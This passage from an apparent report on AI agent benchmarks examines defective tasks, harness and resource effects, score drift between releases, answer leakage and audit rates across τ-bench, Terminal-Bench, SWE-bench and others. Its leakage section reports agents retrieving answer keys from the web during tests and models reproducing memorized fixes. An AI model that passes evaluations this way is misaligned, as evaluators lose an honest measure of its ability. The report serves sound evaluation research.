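The mismatched descriptions can cause even a competent agent to fail. In one conversation, the tool for canceling an order rejects the Japanese phrase for "no longer needed". Its error message repeats the agent's input without listing the accepted values. The agent repeats the call, gets the same error and transfers the customer to a human. Such faults were concentrated in retail. In the airline and telecom domains, GPT-5.6 Sol attributed at most seven failures per agent to the benchmark in either version.

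The choice of model for the simulated user also matters. Yano and colleagues tested three models in Japanese and looked for errors serious enough to affect the result. They found such errors in 18% to 24% of conversations with GLM-5.2 as the user, depending on the agent, and in 34% to 52% with the two Qwen models.

In telecom, where the user also has tools, the machine-translated version had an advantage. Its prompts instruct the agent to ask the user to carry out steps on the phone, and instruct the simulated user to call its tools instead of just describing what it does. Yano and colleagues think this is probably why many models scored higher on the machine-translated version than on J-tau. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored 79.5% on the translation and 64.6% on J-tau.

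These attributions depend on one judging model, and the rates may be lower in English. They also cover only failures, so they can't show how often a careless simulated user helped an agent pass.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work, such as compiling software or training a small model. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and tests grade the result. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks. Its developers had reviewed them by hand and with language models before release, but users soon reported many defects.

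In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which changed 28 of the tasks. Some had drifted because a software package or website they relied on had changed, some allowed too little time, memory or processing power, and some had instructions that did not match their tests. The release post counts nine tasks with drift and eight with insufficient resources. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 with drift, eight with resource or environment problems and 16 with a mismatch between instructions and tests. These add up to more than 28 because some tasks had several defects.

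The two accounts also differ on a task called query-optimize. According to the release post, the instructions asked for PostgreSQL but the tests expected Spark SQL, a different SQL dialect, so the team rewrote the task to use PostgreSQL throughout. Buchanan and colleagues instead report that the tests required the database file to remain identical, byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. Their list of repairs includes changes to the instructions and the time limit but none to the tests, which fits their own account better.

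The repairs had very different effects. These are some of the largest changes in pass rate, along with query-optimize:

| Task | Parts changed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests, time, memory, processors | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions, tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
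| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions, memory | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| query-optimize | Instructions, time | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The first five tasks account for about 63% of the total change. Agents had often solved them correctly, but the old tests rejected the solutions. In overfull-hbox, however, the tests passed wrong answers because a broken build had left them with nothing to compare against.

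The pass rate rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. The average across the 28 rose from 34.6% to 48.1%, which adds about four points to the full benchmark score. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points and moved up three places, but the ranking otherwise changed little. The two weakest of the 19 agents scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents still failed them.

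In an earlier set of corrections, the company Z.ai fixed faults in the environment, including a missing package that Claude Code needed to run without crashing. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reported that its environment fixes raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, with no change to the instructions.

### Memory and time limits

The strictness of a container's memory limit can change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, using the same Claude model and harness. The settings ranged from stopping a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources to having no cap.

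Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under the strictest resource limit to 2.1% with three times the resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Tripling the resources hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose faster than the errors fell, and it ended 6 points higher than under the strictest limit.

The extra memory had begun to make some tasks easier. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a lot of software, which uses up a small container's memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the calculation from scratch and need much less memory. Both approaches can work with a generous memory limit, but a tight one favors the second, so the two settings measure somewhat different skills.

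The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match. Scores vary by a similar amount between repeated runs with the same setup. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that a single-run score on SWE-bench Verified could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked.

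Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of all failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. The share was 68% with the Claude Code harness and 18% with Gemini CLI. These figures exclude about 27% of the original trials, which had infrastructure errors such as crashed containers or interrupted model services.

At the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. Allowing agents up to 32 times as long closed this gap, and for GPT-5.4 mini it reduced a gap of 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's apparent advantage was therefore speed. Speed is useful in practice, but a reader who sees only the usual scores could mistake it for an ability to solve harder tasks.

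### How much the scaffold matters

Results on other benchmarks point the same way, though the size of the effect varies. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran three OpenAI models on a set of software-repair tasks:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The largest model led the smallest by 13.1 points with the Terminus-2 harness but by only 2.6 points with Codex. The smallest model also scored higher than the middle one with Codex.

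A new scaffold changed the conclusion about CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. HAL's team first published results for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own CORE-Agent scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then got far better results from the same model with a scaffold based on Claude Code, especially once a few grading errors had been fixed. The team spent three days validating his results and declared the benchmark solved, the week after the first result came out.

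A model developer's own scaffold isn't always better than a third party's. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a simple loop of acting and observing. Neither product increased the measured length of task that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model with both Terminus-2 and its developer's own harness. On average, differences between models were 5.2 times as large as differences between harnesses. This is reassuring for comparisons between strong and weak models, but the average is little help in comparing two similar models run with different harnesses, as the results on SWE-Bench Pro show.

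Moving a benchmark into a new harness can also break its tasks. Shi and colleagues found four tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark with simulated events, in which their software never triggered the events the checker was waiting for, so every agent ran out of time whatever it did.

### Scores from different releases of τ²-bench

The harness and the answer keys also change between releases, sometimes without a warning that scores are no longer comparable. Liu found that release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench substantially changed the scoring criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks in release 0.2.0, while the database and the policy stayed the same. The list of changes included the corrections but not their effect on score comparisons.

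To measure that effect, Liu regraded 800 saved airline conversations from four models under the new criteria. The verdict changed in 77 of them, in both directions. The models' scores shifted by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. Scores from the old and new criteria can therefore differ by several points even if the agents are equally good.

Re-grading old conversations to make them comparable can introduce errors. Some telecom files came from agents that worked without a simulated user. The re-grading program recognized these files by the agent's name, which was slightly different in four of them. For those four, it rebuilt the environment without the user's tools, so calls to those tools failed. Under release 1.0.1, the program printed warnings but continued, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. A reader who hadn't seen the original scores might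 attribute the low ones to a weak agent.

Even a careful correction can change a ranking. Release 1.0.1 also fixed the grading of banking tasks, and this time the developers announced that older scores were not comparable and published results from before and after the fix. In Liu's check, no pass became a failure, but the correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 submissions. The τ²-bench leaderboard lists the new scores for release 2.0.0 on a separate tab.

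Other benchmarks have adopted stricter rules. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary computer work, fixes the versions of its tasks, websites, code and system images for each release and allows comparisons only within one release. Terminal-Bench now uses its version number to show what a change requires. If the first digit changes, as it did in version 4.0, evaluators have to rerun their agents. If the second changes, they can regrade the saved attempts, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

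## How do answers leak to agents, and what does leakage do to a defective task?

An agent can also pass a task because it already has the answer. Answers can leak by at least five routes. The Mei Davis task, in which a customer wants to return a bottle and hear how much she would save, can illustrate them:

| Route | How the Mei Davis answer could leak |
|---|---|
| Training data | The model trained on the benchmark's public files, including the correct return and both amounts. |
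| Near-copies in training data | The model trained on a similar task, with another customer who can either return or exchange and wants the larger saving. |
| Worked examples | The agent's prompt includes a solved conversation with Mei Davis as a demonstration. |
| Web search | The agent searches the web during the test and finds the answer key. |
| Environment | The expected result is stored somewhere the agent can read. |

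A τ-bench agent can use only its 15 tools, so it cannot search the web or open files, but agents in many other benchmarks can.

Developers usually filter training data for text that matches a benchmark word for word, so a near-copy of a task with new names and wording passes the filter. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data from the later training stages of Olmo 3, an open model, for such near-copies. They then trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on natural and artificial near-copies. Scores rose even on items from the same benchmark that had no copy in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, near-copies could raise scores as much as exact copies did. Training on items that only covered similar subjects had no such effect.

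An environment can contain an answer because the checker needs it, an earlier task left it behind, or a software project's records include later changes. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend isolating agents from the expected results, clearing leftover data before each task and freezing the environment when the benchmark is released.

### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

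OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of answers in training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the original problem report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. The projects and the benchmark are public, and many companies train models on such material.

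OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, original fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it varied its approach to find out what the other model had memorized. After each turn, a judging model assessed how much new detail about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. Finally, OpenAI's researchers manually reviewed the examples they published.

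All three models reproduced parts of the fix or the description for some tasks, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's identifier, and gave details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers of the change. This is hard to explain except by memory.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of a description that almost states the repair, which is to avoid a database query when the username is missing. But it also produced a second condition, about a missing password, that wasn't in the hint.
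- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines. Claude could have learned them from an older version of the project without ever seeing the fix.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks gave a strong result for each model, so the probe shows that exposure occurred in models from three companies, but not how common it was. A model may also have seen an answer that it failed to reproduce.

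### When a pass is a warning sign

Remembered details are especially useful when a task is defective. In django-14725, for example, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the request doesn't specify, so an agent that solves the described problem another way fails.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that such a parameter had been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the web framework Django. Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model's information came from the release notes. OpenAI gives this case as an example from a group of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though reviewers had judged them almost impossible.

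A pass on such a task is much stronger evidence of exposure than a pass on a sound one. Let *p* be the initial estimate of the chance that a model has seen the answer. Let *e* be its chance of passing if it has, and *g* its chance if it hasn't. After a pass, the estimate becomes

$$P(\text{seen} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{pe}{pe + (1-p)g}$$

Suppose that *p* is 30% and *e* is 80%. The result then depends on how easily a model can pass without having seen the answer:

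| Task | Chance of passing unseen (*g*) | Estimated chance of exposure after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sound task of moderate difficulty | 70% | 33% |
| Choice between two equally plausible credit cards | 50% | 41% |
| Tests that require an unmentioned name | 2% | 94% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and some unmentioned names are easier to guess than others. In another task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, and OpenAI concedes that some models might guess this name. Some of the 31 passes may therefore have come from good guesses.

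A wrong answer key can also reveal that an agent has seen the answers. In the τ²-bench flight task with the key "1628", an agent that adds up the right flights gets $708. If it reports $1,628 instead, it has either seen the key or made the same mistake as the key's author. The published corrections to τ-bench could be used to test for this. A model that matched the old, wrong keys far more often than similar models would be suspect. The test would have to exclude mistakes that agents often make without seeing the key, such as giving compensation too readily.

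Leakage also makes defects harder to find. Reviewers often start with tasks that agents rarely pass. OpenAI, for example, audited problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Once another model passes one of these tasks from memory, the task looks merely difficult, and reviewers have less reason to check it. The task also gives an advantage to models that have seen the answer, since equally capable models that haven't seen it fail. Adding the parameter's name to the request would remove most of this advantage.

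This evidence doesn't show that memory explains most of a model's score. *Benchmark Contamination*, part of an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes another method, in which a Claude model compared each generated fix with the original and estimated the probability that the fix came from memory, discounting similarities that any competent solution would have. According to *Section 6*, from the same summary, Mythos Preview's SWE-bench results held up however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect fixes. But this method relies on signs of memory in the finished code, and a model that remembers only the name `edit_only` could write the rest itself and leave few of them.

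### Answers found on the web

An agent that can search the web can find a benchmark's answers online without having memorized them. Researchers at Scale Labs called this *search-time contamination* after finding that agents had retrieved pages from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmark datasets.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured the problem on six sets of medical questions, mainly with the search agent Tongyi DeepResearch. They used a language model to determine whether a retrieved page contained the answer. The question-level counts in their paper give these rates:

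| Benchmark | Questions | Questions whose answer the agent found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the detector found only 83.3% of the leaks that human reviewers identified in Medbullets. The rates also depend on the agent. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

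Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. This probably overstates the effect of copied answers. The estimate may come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on those where its searches returned no pages related to benchmarks or exams (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which can't have added more than about 2 points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better when no such pages appeared, so the groups of questions probably differed in difficulty.

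Fewer cases are known in agent benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found eight on AssistantBench, whose tasks require looking things up on websites. The agents had come across the correct answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. In two of the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent carried on without using the answer.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, Hamin and Edelman report results for 40 cybersecurity tasks from the Cybench benchmark. They identified three instances in which GPT-5 solved a task using a solution from the web, one such instance for o3, and none for the other models tested.

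### What is known about BFCL and τ-bench

Both tool-calling suites have public tasks and answer keys, so developers can easily train on them, deliberately or not. Sierra's leaderboard also links to complete trajectories, and *TRACER* (2026) built a new dataset from successful trajectories on public leaderboards. Publishing trajectories lets outsiders check scores, but each successful one is also a worked solution. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page offers its trajectories only in encrypted form.

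Nobody has published a rate for how many BFCL or τ-bench answers current models have memorized, or measured how much this raises their scores. Nobody appears to have run a probe like OpenAI's on either suite. BFCL's web-search tasks could also leak answers during a test, but the rate is unmeasured.

According to the changelog on Gorilla's page, BFCL's developers released the "live" part of the suite, which uses functions and requests from users, in August 2024. *STAR* (2026) explains that the live tasks were meant to reduce contamination and bias, because models trained on public data may have seen the original tasks.

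Models tend to score lower on the live tasks. In *TOUMAII* (2026), an unmodified IBM Granite model scored 87.0% on the original part and 76.5% on the live part. *FunReason* (2025) takes its own model's smaller gap of 6.7 points as evidence against overfitting.

But a gap alone can't show memorization, because the live tasks differ in other ways. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that they are noisier and include ambiguous requests and tools with nested parameters. They are therefore likely to be harder, and more likely to have several correct calls. The live tasks have also been public for more than two years, so a recent model may have seen both parts.

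*MidTool* (2026), which presents a training dataset for tool use, reports one of the few direct checks for leaked benchmark text. The team searched the dataset for text from BFCL version 3, τ²-bench and MCP-Universe. The search flagged fewer than 20 passages, all for similarity to BFCL, and on inspection these were generic documentation with no benchmark tasks or answers. This is good evidence that the dataset contains no exact copies, but it doesn't rule out near-copies and can't show what other models have trained on.

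The best-documented leak in τ-bench was in an agent's prompt. Kapoor and colleagues ran the airline tasks with an agent from the official repository that receives several solved examples. After spending about $1,000, they searched the trajectories with Docent, a tool that uses language models to look for particular behaviors. They found that the file of examples contained tasks from the test set. They discarded the results, and Princeton removed them from its leaderboard in December 2025. Kapoor and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 tasks had leaked or how much the leak had raised the scores.

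Training on tasks that resemble τ-bench is common, and developers usually disclose it. *APIGen-MT* (2025) describes a program that combines τ-bench's tools into new tasks, simulates the conversations and keeps the successful ones. This produced about 5,000 conversations, and *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) reports that another team generated 90,000 more from them. *WRIT* (2026) adds 2,000 conversations built from the tools and policies of τ²-bench, and describes this as specialization for one environment.

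This is a sensible way for a company to train an agent for its own shop. But the benchmark score then mostly measures how well the agent has learned τ-bench's shop and airline. A reader can't fairly compare that score with the score of a model that never encountered their rules.

Some developers train on the benchmark tasks themselves. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) uses the same 50 airline tasks to build its training data and to test the agent, although with new conversations, and calls this a "seen-task" setting. *SEAL* (2026) splits BFCL's 800 multi-turn tasks into 400 for training and 400 for testing, with no scenario in both halves. This prevents the agent from copying answers, but Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that the agent may still improve in ways that don't carry over to other benchmarks. *SEAL* also tests its agent on BFCL's web-search and memory tasks, which is a better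 check of general ability.

### How well the defenses work

**Private tasks** give the best protection against training on the answers. OpenAI used them for GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, and it calls this approach resource-intensive. Keeping tasks private may also let wrong answer keys last longer, because outside users can't find and report them, as they did with many of the faults in τ-bench and Terminal-Bench.

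As a compromise, NIST suggests publishing the requests and sharing the solutions only with people who ask for them. Reviewers need the solutions. In NIST's work, models that searched trajectories for shortcuts were more reliable when they had information about the intended solution.

Fresh tasks protect a benchmark from leaked answers for a while. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) presents a program for generating functions that depend on each other's results. The agent has to work out the right sequence of calls to compute a value. Since each task is newly generated, no model can have memorized its answer. However, these artificial chains test only part of what a customer-service agent has to do.

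*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) gives some evidence that new tasks are less likely to have leaked. The team hid one wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to reproduce its exact wording, which is very hard to do without having seen the question. Models succeeded much less often on newly generated datasets than on three older public ones. Tool-calling tasks usually have no answer options, so this test doesn't directly apply to them.

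New tasks are no longer protected from leakage once they are public. *TensorBench* (2026), a new coding benchmark, acknowledges that its tasks, trajectories and successful solutions could enter later training data. OpenAI's probe already found some contamination in the newer SWE-bench Pro, though the cases were fewer and milder and no model reproduced a complete fix.

**Marker strings**, also called canary strings, are unique sequences of characters that authors put in a benchmark's files so that model developers can find the files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these strings and protecting published datasets with passwords. Markers work only if developers filter for them and every copy keeps the string. They wouldn't have helped with django-14725, because the release notes belonged to Django, not the benchmark.

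A marker also doesn't stop an agent from opening a page during the test. Evaluators can block known sites. According to NIST, Scale AI found that blocking Hugging Face lowered models' performance by about 15%, though not necessarily by 15 points of a full benchmark score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found answers on exam-preparation sites and forums, so blocking a single site isn't enough. They recommend isolating agents from the benchmark's files and recording every search.

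**Altered copies** mainly help detect leakage. An evaluator changes the names, numbers or wording of a task but tries to keep the difficulty the same. If a model does much worse on the copies, it may have memorized the originals. τ-bench suits this method well because a program could give every customer and product a new identifier and replay the reference actions to compute the new answer.

An agent can score lower on altered copies of tasks for reasons other than having memorized the originals. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested tool-calling agents on 15,456 altered tasks, and success fell sharply, especially when the alteration affected what the tools returned. Those alterations were meant to disrupt the agents' work, so the drop measures how well the agents cope with disruption and doesn't show memorization.

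Altering a defective task also leaves the defect in place. If an evaluator replaced `edit_only` with another name and still left the name out of the request, a model that had memorized the original would probably fail, but so would almost every other agent, however capable.

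## How common is each defect?

Auditors have reported defects in from none to more than 60% of the tasks in an agent benchmark, with most figures between 10% and 35%. These figures are hard to compare because some auditors counted faulty tasks while others counted wrong verdicts, some looked only at hard tasks, and they set different thresholds for what counts as a defect.

### A survey of 168 benchmarks

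The largest set of figures comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran Auto Benchmark Audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in May 2026. They chose benchmarks reported in at least two of five recent model releases, and added those from the 2025 datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They sampled 100 to 500 tasks from most of the large benchmarks.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 read the request, the answer key and the tests, then had to imagine giving only the request to five experienced developers. An issue is *major* if the request lacks something that even an expert could not supply, or if the tests check for something other than what was requested. It is *minor* if a competent developer could work out what the tests require, but only with deliberate effort. A clear but difficult task has neither kind of issue.

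| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks | Major issue | Minor issues only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Multimodal | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agentic and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
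| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Math | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

The tool reported 14,024 major issues in 8,819 tasks, so a bad task often had more than one. Math tasks were the least affected, probably because most need only a numeric answer, which can be graded with a simple comparison. Wang and colleagues found more major issues in tasks with complicated environments or grading.

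The average of 20.6% for agentic and tool-use tasks is a poor guide to any one suite. The paper's appendix gives counts for each benchmark, including these:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Audited | Major issue | Minor issues only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | Customer service | 114 | 0 | 5 (4.4%) |
| T1 | Planning tool calls in a conversation | 200 | 54 (27.0%) | 53 (26.5%) |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 108 | 44 (40.7%) | 47 (43.5%) |
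| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop software | 369 | 60 (16.3%) | 75 (20.3%) |
| REAL | Copies of real websites | 112 | 17 (15.2%) | 22 (19.6%) |
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated company | 100 | 34 (34.0%) | 27 (27.0%) |

Only 17 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks had no issues at all, while the telecom domain of τ²-bench had no major issues. Cuadron and colleagues note that τ²-bench's developers knew about the vague requests in the older domains when they added telecom. The developers may have taken more care with the new domain. The survey did not cover τ²-bench's airline and retail domains or BFCL, so it has no figures for the tool-calling tasks whose faults are best documented.

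These counts come from an AI auditor, and human reviewers fully agreed with only 73% of the major findings they sampled. The auditor also misses some defects, so the true rates could be lower or higher.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified came from an unusually thorough review. Three engineers independently checked each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

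In its later audit, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems:

- In 35.5% (49 problems), the tests required specific implementation details and rejected other correct solutions.
- In 18.8% (26), the tests covered features that the problem description did not mention.
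- In 5.1% (7), the fault was of another kind.

One of the 26 comes from a code change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate bugs. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so a model that fixes only the described bug fails.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. If *r* is the share of faulty problems among the 362 that nobody audited, the rate for the whole benchmark is

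$$R = \frac{82 + 362r}{500}$$

With *r* = 0 this gives 16.4%, which is the lowest rate consistent with the audit. With *r* = 5% it gives 20%.

o3 kept passing the tests for the unaudited problems, so those tests are probably not impossible, but they could be too easy. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified, or about 26 problems. If none of these were among OpenAI's 82, the two studies together would have found faults in 21.6% of the benchmark.

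OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task repeatedly, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

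Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults in those tasks would raise both rates. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-assisted review.

OpenAI also renamed its categories between the two audits. When a hidden test checked for something the request left out, OpenAI called the fault "wide tests" in SWE-bench Verified and "underspecified prompts" in SWE-bench Pro. Comparing the audits by category could therefore suggest a shift where only the label had changed.

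### Wrong failures in computer-use benchmarks

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures. They collected 150 public trajectories from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model judged all of them. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every one the models had disagreed on.

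| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Checker rejected correct work | Task was broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) | 15.3% |

The causes differed by benchmark. WebArena's text matching rejected correct answers, such as a list of the five posts that recommended a single book. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some encountered a broken search engine or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block programs. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

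The sample contains no passes, so it cannot show how often these benchmarks accept failed work.

### Counts from repairs and new benchmarks

When developers repair a benchmark, the number of tasks they change gives another estimate of the defect rate. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 31.5%. Half were new findings, and the rest had already come up in users' reports or Z.ai's corrections. Counting only the known faults would have given a rate of about 16%.

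The same team tried its method on 34 randomly chosen tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, which draws on 29 benchmarks. The Harbor developers reviewed all 34 by hand. This is one of the few random samples in which people checked every task. They confirmed defects in 12 tasks that the method had flagged (35% of the sample) and found other defects it had missed, including a wrong answer key. But this was a draft, and many of its tasks had just moved to a new format.

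*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) is a set of new τ-bench-style customer-service tasks with emotional customers. Its developers replayed the reference actions automatically and reviewed all 580 tasks by hand. The manual review found 101 tasks (17.4%) that needed correction. The developers corrected these before release, so the rate applies to the drafts, not the published benchmark.

### The audits side by side

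The table adds the audits of tool-calling suites from earlier sections.

| Benchmark and release | Sample | Who judged | What counted | Rate | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, original, airline | All 50 tasks | Cuadron and colleagues | Request lacks detail | 62% | Separately, 36% had a key with the wrong outcome |
| τ-bench, original, retail | All 115 tasks | Cuadron and colleagues | Request lacks detail | 46% | Separately, 7% had a key with the wrong outcome |
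| τ-bench, original, airline | All 50 tasks | Princeton's HAL team | Known fault in grading or specification | 48% | Not given |
| τ²-bench, retail | 112 verdicts | Three experts (Vaghasiya and colleagues) | Wrong verdict | 9.8% | 8 false negatives, 3 false positives |
| τ²-bench, telecom | All 114 tasks | AI auditor (Wang and colleagues) | Major issue | 0% | 4.4% had minor issues |
| BFCL v4 | 200 verdicts | Three experts (Vaghasiya and colleagues) | Wrong verdict | 20.0% | Not given |
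| MCP-Atlas | 89 verdicts | Three experts (Vaghasiya and colleagues) | Wrong verdict | 13.5% | Not given |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 verdicts | Three experts (Vaghasiya and colleagues) | Wrong verdict | 30.5% | Not given |
| ConFETTI | All 506 entries | GPT-5 and a human reviewer (Agarwal and colleagues) | Corrected answer key | 14.0% | 21 wrong values, 14 wrong functions, 7 wrong texts, 29 other |
| τ-Emotion-Bench, draft | All 580 tasks | Its developers | Task needed correction | 17.4% | Not given |
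| 23 agentic and tool-use benchmarks | 3,337 tasks | AI auditor (Wang and colleagues) | Major issue | 20.6% | 20.3% had only minor issues |
| Five computer-use benchmarks | 150 failures | Two models and two groups of people (Dong and colleagues) | Wrong verdict | 15.3% | 10.7% checker, 4.7% broken task |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | All 89 tasks | AI auditors and maintainers (Buchanan and colleagues) | Task needed repair | 31.5% | 16 mismatches between request and tests, 12 drift, 8 environment (some tasks had several) |
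| Harbor-Index, draft | 34 random tasks | Its developers | Any defect | At least 35% | Not given |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 hard tasks of 500 | At least six engineers per task (OpenAI) | Serious fault in tests or description | 59.4% | 35.5% strict tests, 18.8% unrequested features, 5.1% other |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks, of which 286 got a full review | AI agents and a researcher; five engineers per task (OpenAI) | Broken task | 27.4%; 34.1% | Tests that check too little: 4.1%; 9.4% |

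### Tasks, verdicts and failures

A benchmark's defect rate can vary greatly depending on what the auditor divides by. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them have an answer key that accepts only one of two equally good outcomes. An agent can do 80% of the tasks correctly, and on the 20 faulty tasks it picks the accepted outcome half the time.

The agent passes 64 of the 80 sound tasks and fails 16. It does 16 of the 20 faulty tasks correctly, but the checker fails eight of those. It gets the other four faulty tasks wrong. Eight of the 28 failures are therefore wrong verdicts.

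| What the auditor measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks among all tasks | 20 of 100 | 20% |
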